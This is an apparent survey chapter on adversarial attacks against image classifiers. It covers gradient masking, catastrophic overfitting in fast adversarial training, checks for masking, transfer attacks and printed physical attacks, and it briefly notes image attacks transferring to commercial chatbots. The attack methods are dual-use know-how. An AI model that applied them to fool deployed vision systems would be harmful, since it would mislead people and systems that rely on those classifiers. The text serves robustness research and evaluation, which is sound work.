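The trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, and the plain step added fewer than five percentage points to that error. Taking a random step first added almost 43 points with the same number of gradients. On this network, the random step increased the error more than a second gradient did. Examples made on Inception v4, a different, ordinarily trained network, caused 36.3% error, about ten points more than the plain step caused using the trained network's own gradients. The random step also increased the error of the ordinary networks, which suggests that their loss is somewhat distorted near the images too.

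Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM images was more than 90% accurate under R+FGSM but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD.

To prevent gradient masking, ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, so that the network in training cannot weaken the attack. In one Inception v3 trained this way, the single-step attack produced 18% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, almost the same share as in the ordinary network. Its ImageNet error under the single-step attack was 43.3%, compared with 26.6% for the network with masked gradients. Testing with only that attack would have ranked the masked network higher, although the ensemble-trained network made fewer errors on the strongest attack transferred from other networks (33.4%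 compared with 40.8%). Ensemble adversarial training did not make networks robust to iterative white-box attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training does not always end in the degenerate solution. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, found that a network can first become robust to PGD and then lose nearly all of that robustness within an epoch, or one pass over the training data. They named this catastrophic overfitting. They also found that it often disappeared when FGSM started from a random point:

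$$\delta_0\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xJ(x+\delta_0,y))\big)$$

Each pixel starts from its own random value between −ε and ε, whereas R+FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. The step size α can also exceed ε, because clipping enforces the budget. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the test attack is 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

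| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

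Early stopping measures accuracy under PGD on a few training images and ends training when that accuracy collapses. This preserves some robustness, but training ends too soon, so clean accuracy reaches only about 71%.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with random starts is as effective as PGD training. Their conclusion holds when the comparison is with the 45.80% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training on CIFAR-10, but Mądry's network had a different architecture and was tested against a weaker attack. Under identical conditions, PGD training was 4.6 points better, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12. On ImageNet, FGSM training with random starts gave 43.43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255.

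Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step had been almost as damaging as many. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

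*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* gives a more detailed record, from CIFAR-10 networks saved every few batches during FGSM training at the same budget. Most of the collapse took only 75 batches. Over the 100 batches around it, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well. The images with the smallest margins tended to fail first. The similarity between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave a short warning. A few of Lin's abnormal adversarial examples also appear before a collapse.

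The same paper examines why training does not correct the collapse. It reports an experiment that moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training on the single-step loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. The paper's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. This worked with the paper's own training method, but not with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

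*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. On this account, the perturbation acts as the trigger, and the network overfits to it. That would help explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse, as in the tests for label leaking.

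### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work because they expose the network to more varied perturbations, including ones that change some pixels by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results are strong evidence against this. Their PGD-trained networks kept about 50% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, even though every training perturbation moved each pixel by exactly ε.

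They argued instead that random starts make the perturbation shorter. A pixel that starts near +ε and steps downwards may not reach −ε, so it ends somewhere inside the budget. For d pixel values and a step size α between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt d\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At α = 1.25ε, the best setting in Wong and colleagues' table, the formula gives a perturbation 0.89 times as long as an ordinary FGSM perturbation. The leading error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the length, so it shrinks by about a fifth. At α = 2ε, where random starts failed completely, the formula gives the full FGSM length because such a large step takes every pixel to one end of its range.

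If step length is what matters, shortening the ordinary FGSM step should help as much as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM steps of 7/255 and no random start, then tested them at 8/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for full-length FGSM steps.

Random starts therefore shift the collapse to larger perturbations without removing its cause. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. Random starts extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD fell to 0%. At 16/255, random starts with early stopping gave 22.24%, whereas ten-step PGD training gave 30.65%.

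The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Most of its ReLU units were off for a clean image, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

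Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the training loss:

$$\Omega=\mathbb E_{\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y),\;\nabla_xJ(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

where η is uniform noise within the budget. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so a network can't reduce it by shrinking them. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255. However, it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, because the computer has to differentiate a quantity that already contains gradients.

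### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including added noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Comparing them from their own papers is difficult because architectures and training schedules differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with three runs each. The table gives a selection of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255:

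| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random starts | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| SSAT, which varies the step size | 51.46% | 38.33% | 35 minutes |
| ELLE, which penalises local nonlinearity | 47.19% | 32.46% | 49 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
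| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods almost match PGD training in much less time. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, was half a percentage point behind PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100, but 0.1 points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. GradAlign lost most of its speed advantage in this comparison and took longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet.

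FGSM training scores 37.28% here but scored 0.00% in Wong and colleagues' experiment, largely because the benchmark discards the epochs after a collapse. It keeps the version of each network that does best under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table shows what each method can achieve with such monitoring, but not how often it collapses. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed at some point.

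Selecting models by their accuracy under PGD can also miss gradient masking. ELLE's accuracy over three runs had a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3.5 under ten-step PGD. Two runs at about 47% and one near 3% would fit these figures, which suggests that one network passed the ten-step check with almost no real robustness. SSAT lost 13 points of accuracy between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, while PGD training with averaged weights lost less than four. Without AutoAttack, SSAT would have seemed more robust than random starts on CIFAR-10.

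Some newer methods change the training loss and leave the attack alone. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, with curvature of at most 1/2. If z and z′ are the logits before and after the attack, then

$$J(z')\le J(z)+(z'-z)\cdot(p-e_y)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

Training on the right-hand side penalises any large change in the logits as well as a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign and from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise. It lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM with random starts.

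You and Lee attribute this exception to the poor quality of the perturbations. The bound limits the loss only at the image the training attack produces, so it does not protect against damaging images that the attack misses. A collapse would also fit the results. Clean accuracy fell from 84.32% to 71.13%, close to that of Wong and colleagues' early-stopped networks. You and Lee likewise kept the version with the best accuracy under PGD.

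### Masking from other sources

Gradient masking can also arise without adversarial training. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, often 100, then uses that network's outputs as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. The second network learns to produce much larger logits to compensate for the division, which is removed at test time. In Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, the absolute logits for an image summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. With logits this large, most gradients round to zero, as in the logistic model with weights 100 times larger.

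In the original evaluation of distillation on MNIST, the success rate of an earlier attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use differences between logits, succeeded against distilled networks on every image from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the average maximum-norm change they needed was 0.18 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.023 for the distilled network and 0.013 for the ordinary one, and 0.023 is still only about six brightness levels.

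Rounding does not fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax should restore the gradients, yet FGSM still failed after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Gradients can vanish even in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for ballot images and found zero gradients in two of the architectures after ordinary training. These networks often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1, and the zero gradients came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The paper solved the problem with a modified version of the DLR loss.

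Other defences interfere with gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called these obfuscated gradients and developed a countermeasure for each of the three types they found:

| Type | Cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation with no useful derivative, or numerical instability | Replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
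| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop that processes the image before classification | Search among images that the loop leaves unchanged |

The four-pixel classifier can illustrate shattered gradients. Suppose it rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. Rounding does not change the original image, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), so the score is still 1.3. But small changes to a pixel now have no effect, so every slope is zero, FGSM does not change the image, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. If the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, FGSM recovers the original pattern. At ε = 0.2 this pattern still lowers the score to −0.3, because the altered pixels are also exact tenths.

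Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and to 55% for the seventh on MNIST. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had combined theirs with adversarial training.

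The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it. Na and colleagues' cascade training kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about half that ε.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, shown in the last five rows below, and caution that these signs may not detect every case. The first two rows are checks from other work discussed in this section.

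| Check | Warning sign | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the gradient with random noise | The attack does about as much damage as before | A gradient with no useful information |
| Take a random step before FGSM | Error rises sharply | A distortion confined to the area right next to the image |
| Compare one step with many | The single step does more damage | An iterative attack that gets stuck where one step does not |
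| Attack with examples made on another network | They do more damage than the network's own gradients | Gradients that are a worse guide than another network's |
| Remove the limit on ε | Some images survive | An attack that cannot succeed at any budget |
| Try many random points within the budget | They include errors where the gradient attack found none | Errors so common that even a blind search finds them |
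| Increase ε | Error does not rise | An attack that gains nothing from a larger budget |

The Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues trained would have failed the last check. Its ImageNet accuracy under the single-step attack was 73.5% at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16, although the second budget is eight times larger. Running this check with a single-step attack takes very little computation.

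*Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. Replacing the compression model's gradient with random noise gave similar robustness, so the apparent robustness came from masking. The paper also argues that if a defence fails at large perturbation budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be real. This is weaker evidence, because a larger step can move the image past a distortion that still protects it from smaller steps.

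The random-step check also misses some cases. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM passed it with more than 90% accuracy, and only PGD exposed the problem. Random search is an even weaker check. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points, but even then a failed search is little evidence against rare adversarial perturbations.

A tester who compares FGSM with an iterative attack has to run the iterative attack for enough steps. After the collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD defeated it. Each step moved a pixel by only 2/255, so three steps could cover at most 6/255 of the 8/255 budget. If an iterative attack lowers accuracy much more than FGSM does, the FGSM result is misleading, but the iterative result may still overstate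 robustness. Transferred examples and gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack can reveal this because they don't depend on the target network's gradients.

Only a proof can completely rule out gradient masking. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method on small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It certified that the networks were robust on 96.8% of test digits after FGSM training with random starts and on 96.7% after PGD training. At ε = 0.3, and for networks trained on larger datasets, the calculation was too slow to finish.

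## Transfer, printed photographs and attackers outside the pixel budget

FGSM accuracy describes an attacker who has the network's weights and can edit the numbers that enter it. Other attackers have to fool a network they have never seen, or show a picture to a camera and hope that the alteration survives. FGSM does less damage than iterative attacks to a known network, but Kurakin and colleagues found that its examples carried over better to other networks, and in a separate study that they also survived printing and photography better. The table gives results for Inception v3 at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale:

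| Attack | Error on the attacked network | Successful examples that also fooled a second network | Successful examples undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 100% | 13% | 72.2% |

The order of the three attacks in the first column is the reverse of their order in the other two.

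### Fooling a network the attacker has never seen

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made on. An attacker without access to the target network's weights can therefore train or download a substitute, make adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the target.

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. They altered 1,000 random photographs to fool each network. An attack succeeded if the source network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly. The transfer rate is the share of these successful examples that the target network also misclassified. Across the twelve pairings of a source with a different target, the rate was 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46%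 for the basic iterative method and 9–15% for the iterative least-likely-class method.

The transfer rate measures success for an attacker who tries each example on the substitute first and discards the failures. If the attacker instead submits every example, the target's error rate between the two copies of Inception v3 with ordinary activations was 52% for FGSM, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the least-likely-class method. FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method almost disappears because the iterative method fools the source network on more images. If the source network misclassified about 220 of the 1,000 clean images, FGSM fooled it on roughly 430 others and the basic iterative method on roughly 560. At transfer rates of 56% and 46%, about 240 and 260 of these examples would also fool the target.

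FGSM still caused more errors than the basic iterative method in all twelve pairs, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Its lead is clearer in top-5 error, where the figures for the same two networks were 28%, 17% and 12%. About 6% of clean images also produce top-5 errors, so FGSM added about twice as many as the basic iterative method.

These figures also include mistakes that the attack did not cause, because the transfer rate includes images that the target misclassified even in their clean form. Some of the errors behind the 13% for the least-likely-class method would therefore have occurred anyway.

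A larger budget helps adversarial examples transfer even when it adds few successes on the source network. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of successful examples on the source network rose by less than 1%, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

### Why extra steps can reduce transfer

A single step can transfer even if two networks have only slightly similar gradients. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the input gradients of the source and target networks, and suppose that the two slopes at each pixel follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and correlation r. The expected first-order gain in the target's loss from the source's FGSM step is then

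$$\mathbb E\left[\varepsilon\, g_B\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_A)\right]=r\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\|g_B\|_1$$

A transferred attack achieves a fraction r of the gain predicted for an attack computed on the target itself. For an image of 299 × 299 colour pixels, the full gain is about 413 times the effect of typical noise of the same size, so a transferred step with r = 0.02 still has about eight times the effect of the noise.

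Iterative attacks compute their later gradients at images already altered to raise the source network's loss, so those gradients increasingly reflect details of the source that the target may not share. The budget makes this harmful to transfer, because a pixel that moves up to exploit a peculiarity of the source can't also move down to exploit a weakness that both networks have. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network in this way but did not test the idea.

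The size of the perturbations may also contribute. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, while iterative attacks sometimes move some by less. FGSM therefore tends to distort the image more overall, which could harm any classifier. Comparing attacks at the same L2 norm would help separate the two explanations.

Later iterative attacks took the lead in transfer as well. Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), kept a running sum of past gradients and stepped along its sign:

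$$m_{k+1}=\mu\,m_k+\frac{\nabla_xJ(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_xJ(x_k,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\}$$

With μ = 0, this is the basic iterative method, since dividing a gradient by its norm does not change its signs. With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally, so a detail that affects the gradient at only one step has less influence on the direction. These examples transferred better than those from FGSM or the basic iterative method, and they still fooled the source network almost every time. Iteration therefore does not have to reduce transfer, and FGSM's advantage in 2016 was over two particular iterative attacks. The result fits the overfitting account, but the size of the perturbation may also contribute, because a steadier direction moves more pixels to the limit.

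How well an attack transfers depends on how similar the networks are. Kurakin and colleagues used four networks from one family, all trained on the same data, which should favour the attacker. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that PGD perturbations transferred poorly between vision transformers and ResNets in either direction. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which transfer also weakened when the source and target differed in training data or class balance. A real attacker may know none of this about the target. Attacks can still transfer to closed systems. The essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* describes image attacks that carried over to the older commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 3.

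### Printing and photographing the altered images

An attacker whose image reaches the classifier through a camera cannot set pixel values exactly. In the panda example from 2014, the change was apparently too small even to survive saving the picture as an ordinary image file. Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 16 brightness levels, which an image file can store, and checked whether the changes survived being printed and photographed.

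They printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. They held the phone by hand, pointed roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find the images, correct the perspective and crop each image to its original size. For each attack and budget they used 102 randomly chosen images, and Inception v3 classified both the original files and the photographs.

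To measure how many attacks the process undid, they defined a destruction rate. Let C(x) be 1 if the network classifies image x correctly and 0 if not, let $x'$ be the adversarial version of x, and let T be the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. Then

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)\,C\big(T(x'_k)\big)}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\big(1-C(x'_k)\big)}$$

Among the attacks that worked on the original files, the destruction rate is the fraction whose photographs the network classified correctly. A low rate is good for the attacker.

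| Attack | Destroyed, ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Accuracy lost on photographs, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 43.4 points |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 23.9 points |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 11.1 points |

The last column compares photographs of altered images with photographs of clean ones, because printing and photographing cause some errors without any attack. The destruction rate alone would not show which attack did the most damage, since an attack could have a low rate after fooling the network on only a few images, if nearly all of those still fooled it when photographed. FGSM does best on both measures. The samples are small, and the 12.5% figure comes from about 50 successful attacks, so its sampling error is about 5 points either way. But FGSM's advantage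 over the least-likely-class method is far too large to be chance.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute FGSM's advantage to its coarser perturbations, since the printer and camera are more likely to erase the subtler patterns that iterative attacks find. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, they selected only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when altered. At ε = 16, this selection lowered the destruction rate to 5.1% for FGSM but raised it to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The iterative attacks seem to reach high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values that the camera does not reproduce. This resembles the overfitting account of transfer, with the camera in place of the second network.

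They also applied simpler changes digitally to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. FGSM examples were again the hardest to destroy.

Blur matters more than brightness because it can cancel an attack's changes to neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack changes six pixels in a row by +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε, +ε and −ε. Brightening the whole image leaves these differences in place, but averaging each pixel with its neighbour cancels them. If the changes are +ε for three pixels and then −ε for three, the same averaging cancels them only at the boundary. A pattern that keeps the same sign over larger areas therefore survives blur better.

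Kurakin and colleagues also showed a handful of printed images to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app's predictions changed from the right label to a wrong one. This was a demonstration, and they did not measure a success rate.

### Moving the camera

The crops in the printing experiment restored each image to its original size and position, which an attacker can't count on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested what happens when the distance and angle change. They attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, using 100 cropped photographs of stop signs. Their budget for FGSM was 51 levels out of 255, more than three times the largest budget in the printing experiment. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, meant to correspond to several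 metres for a full-sized sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative sign method | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At 1.5 metres, the detector found the altered signs about as often as the clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail in the perturbations, which a camera can't resolve from further away. At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack still worked well and FGSM hardly worked, the reverse of their ranking in the printing experiment. FGSM therefore has no general advantage when the images are photographed.

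The destruction rates depend on only about eleven signs, because the detector found just 11% of the clean cropped signs before printing. At 1.5 metres it also missed most of the clean signs, which left little room for the attacks to lower the detection rate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was inefficient because it pushed every detector output towards zero, including irrelevant ones, instead of targeting the confidence that a stop sign was present.

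One of their results also runs against the general pattern. The FGSM perturbations they computed for 30 signs on a separate traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. Detection fell from 30% for clean signs to 7% for perturbed ones at 1.5 metres, and from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the classifier produced coarser patterns. An attack can therefore work best at a distance other than the shortest.

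They then fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. It called one sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. In a laboratory test, the detector labelled an FGSM sign a toilet, but only from one angle about 20 centimetres away. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames. Such a vote would depend on close-range frames, since at the longer distance the detector missed most clean signs too.

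Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. OpenAI researchers soon did so, with images that kept fooling Inception v3 at different scales and angles. Boing Boing's *Techniques for reliably fooling AI machine-vision classifiers* (2017) summarises their reply, which also confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. The network had mistaken one picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but recognised it as a cat again after a zoom of 1.002, which moves the pixels at the edge of a 299-pixel-wide image by only 0.3 of a pixel.

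The usual way to make such images is to include the changes of view in the attack's objective. For a target class t and a set 𝒯 of random zooms, rotations and other transformations τ, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal T}\left[\log p_t\big(\tau(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

within a limit on δ. Each step averages gradients over many transformed copies of the image, so a pattern that works at only one scale contributes little. The encyclopaedia article *Adversarial machine learning* describes a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from any angle, and altered stop signs that a vehicle's classifier took for merge or speed-limit signs.

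These results count against the claim in Lu and colleagues' title, but they do not make FGSM a better physical attack. If an FGSM image stops working when the camera moves, that is little evidence that the classifier can withstand an attacker who planned for the movement.

### What a limit on every pixel leaves out

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives a general definition of a threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make. It has two parts: a function d(x, δ) that measures how threatening a change δ is to an image x, and a threshold ε. The attacker may use any change in the set

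$$S(x,d,\varepsilon)=\{\delta : d(x,\delta)\le\varepsilon\}$$

FGSM takes d to be the maximum norm, which does not depend on x. A change of eight levels counts the same in a clear sky, where it may be visible, as in a patch of grass. This simplicity is convenient for research because anyone can check whether an image is within the budget, the best first-order step has a formula, and laboratories can compare results. These advantages hold whether or not an attacker would stay within the limit.

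Many harmless changes exceed the pixel budget. If a picture contains a sharp edge between black and white, sliding the picture sideways by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 levels, almost 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, yet few people would notice. *Lost in Translation* searched for shifts and rotations that keep the whole object in view, and found that modern classifiers still lose accuracy under simple shifts. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) also looked for such failures without using gradients or adding pixel noise.

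Some changes within a budget are easy to see. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that smooth patterns spread over large areas are visible at ε = 16/255, although that was the limit in a public competition. This gave them reason to doubt that the maximum norm measures distortion well.

A change within the pixel budget can alter an image's correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes small changes that led human labellers to put images in a different class, while models with proofs of robustness kept their original prediction. A robustness test would count that prediction as correct. The paper also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less responsive to such changes, so higher robust accuracy can come from insensitivity to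 features that determine the correct label.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) similarly object that researchers usually test a defence with the same kind of attack they trained it on, even though developers can't know in advance every attack a system will face. Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, measures robustness to attacks that a defence's developers did not anticipate.

### Shifted perturbations

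A slight change to FGSM can apparently defeat defences that withstand much stronger attacks. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (August 2025), Amerehi and Healy compute an FGSM perturbation, transform it slightly and then add it to the image. They report that this compromises models considered robust to AutoAttack, including models that do well against ordinary FGSM. They conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond the threat model they assume, and that narrow tests can inflate robustness scores.

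Which of these problems applies depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. If it still changes no pixel by more than ε, the defence was already supposed to resist it, so the earlier robustness score was too high. If it exceeds ε, the score may be correct, but it doesn't cover changes as large as the attacker's.

Sliding the pattern sideways keeps it within the budget. Each pixel receives its neighbour's change, which is still +ε or −ε, and any gap at the border can stay at zero. Rotating or enlarging the pattern also keeps it within the budget if the software computes each new value as a weighted average of old ones, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Some common resizing methods use negative weights and can exceed the budget. Adding a constant c to the whole pattern can produce changes as large as ε + |c|.

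A sideways slide should normally make FGSM weaker. Let q be the share of pixels whose slope has the same sign as that of the neighbour from which they receive their change, and suppose that this does not depend on how steep the slopes are. The first-order gain in loss is then

$$g\cdot\delta=(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

If the signs of neighbouring slopes are unrelated, q is 0.5 and the expected gain is zero, while if three quarters of them agree, half the gain remains. The gain cannot exceed that of ordinary FGSM. If a slide works better, then, the gradient at the original image must be misleading. The random step in R+FGSM exploits the same weakness.

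AutoAttack should usually catch such cases, but it can miss them. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports an attack with a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports a much larger failure. The researchers put a small convolutional network with a skip connection, which lets the image bypass some layers, in front of a frozen classifier and trained the combination for about one epoch. The combined model resisted AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks unusually well, yet adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

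A shifted perturbation could therefore expose a real failure within the budget, particularly in a defence that AutoAttack handles badly. Such a failure is much less plausible in a PGD-trained network that many researchers have attacked. If a slightly shifted FGSM pattern makes the accuracy of a well-tested network collapse, the tester should first check the largest pixel change in the final image, and can then clip the perturbation to ε and rerun the attack. A pattern that fools the network on a certified image must have exceeded the budget.

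The shifted perturbations matter to anyone who deploys the model, even if they leave the budget, because an attacker has no reason to respect the limit used in training. Amerehi and Healy, in another paper from the same year, *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, describe adversarial training as fitted to the attacks it uses. They favour a separate generative model that cleans each image before it reaches the classifier.

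### What real attackers need

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences against small perturbations study an abstract game unconnected to any specific security concern. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and has little reason to make the change invisible. In many other settings, the attacker chooses the starting image, so nobody has an original to compare with the altered one.

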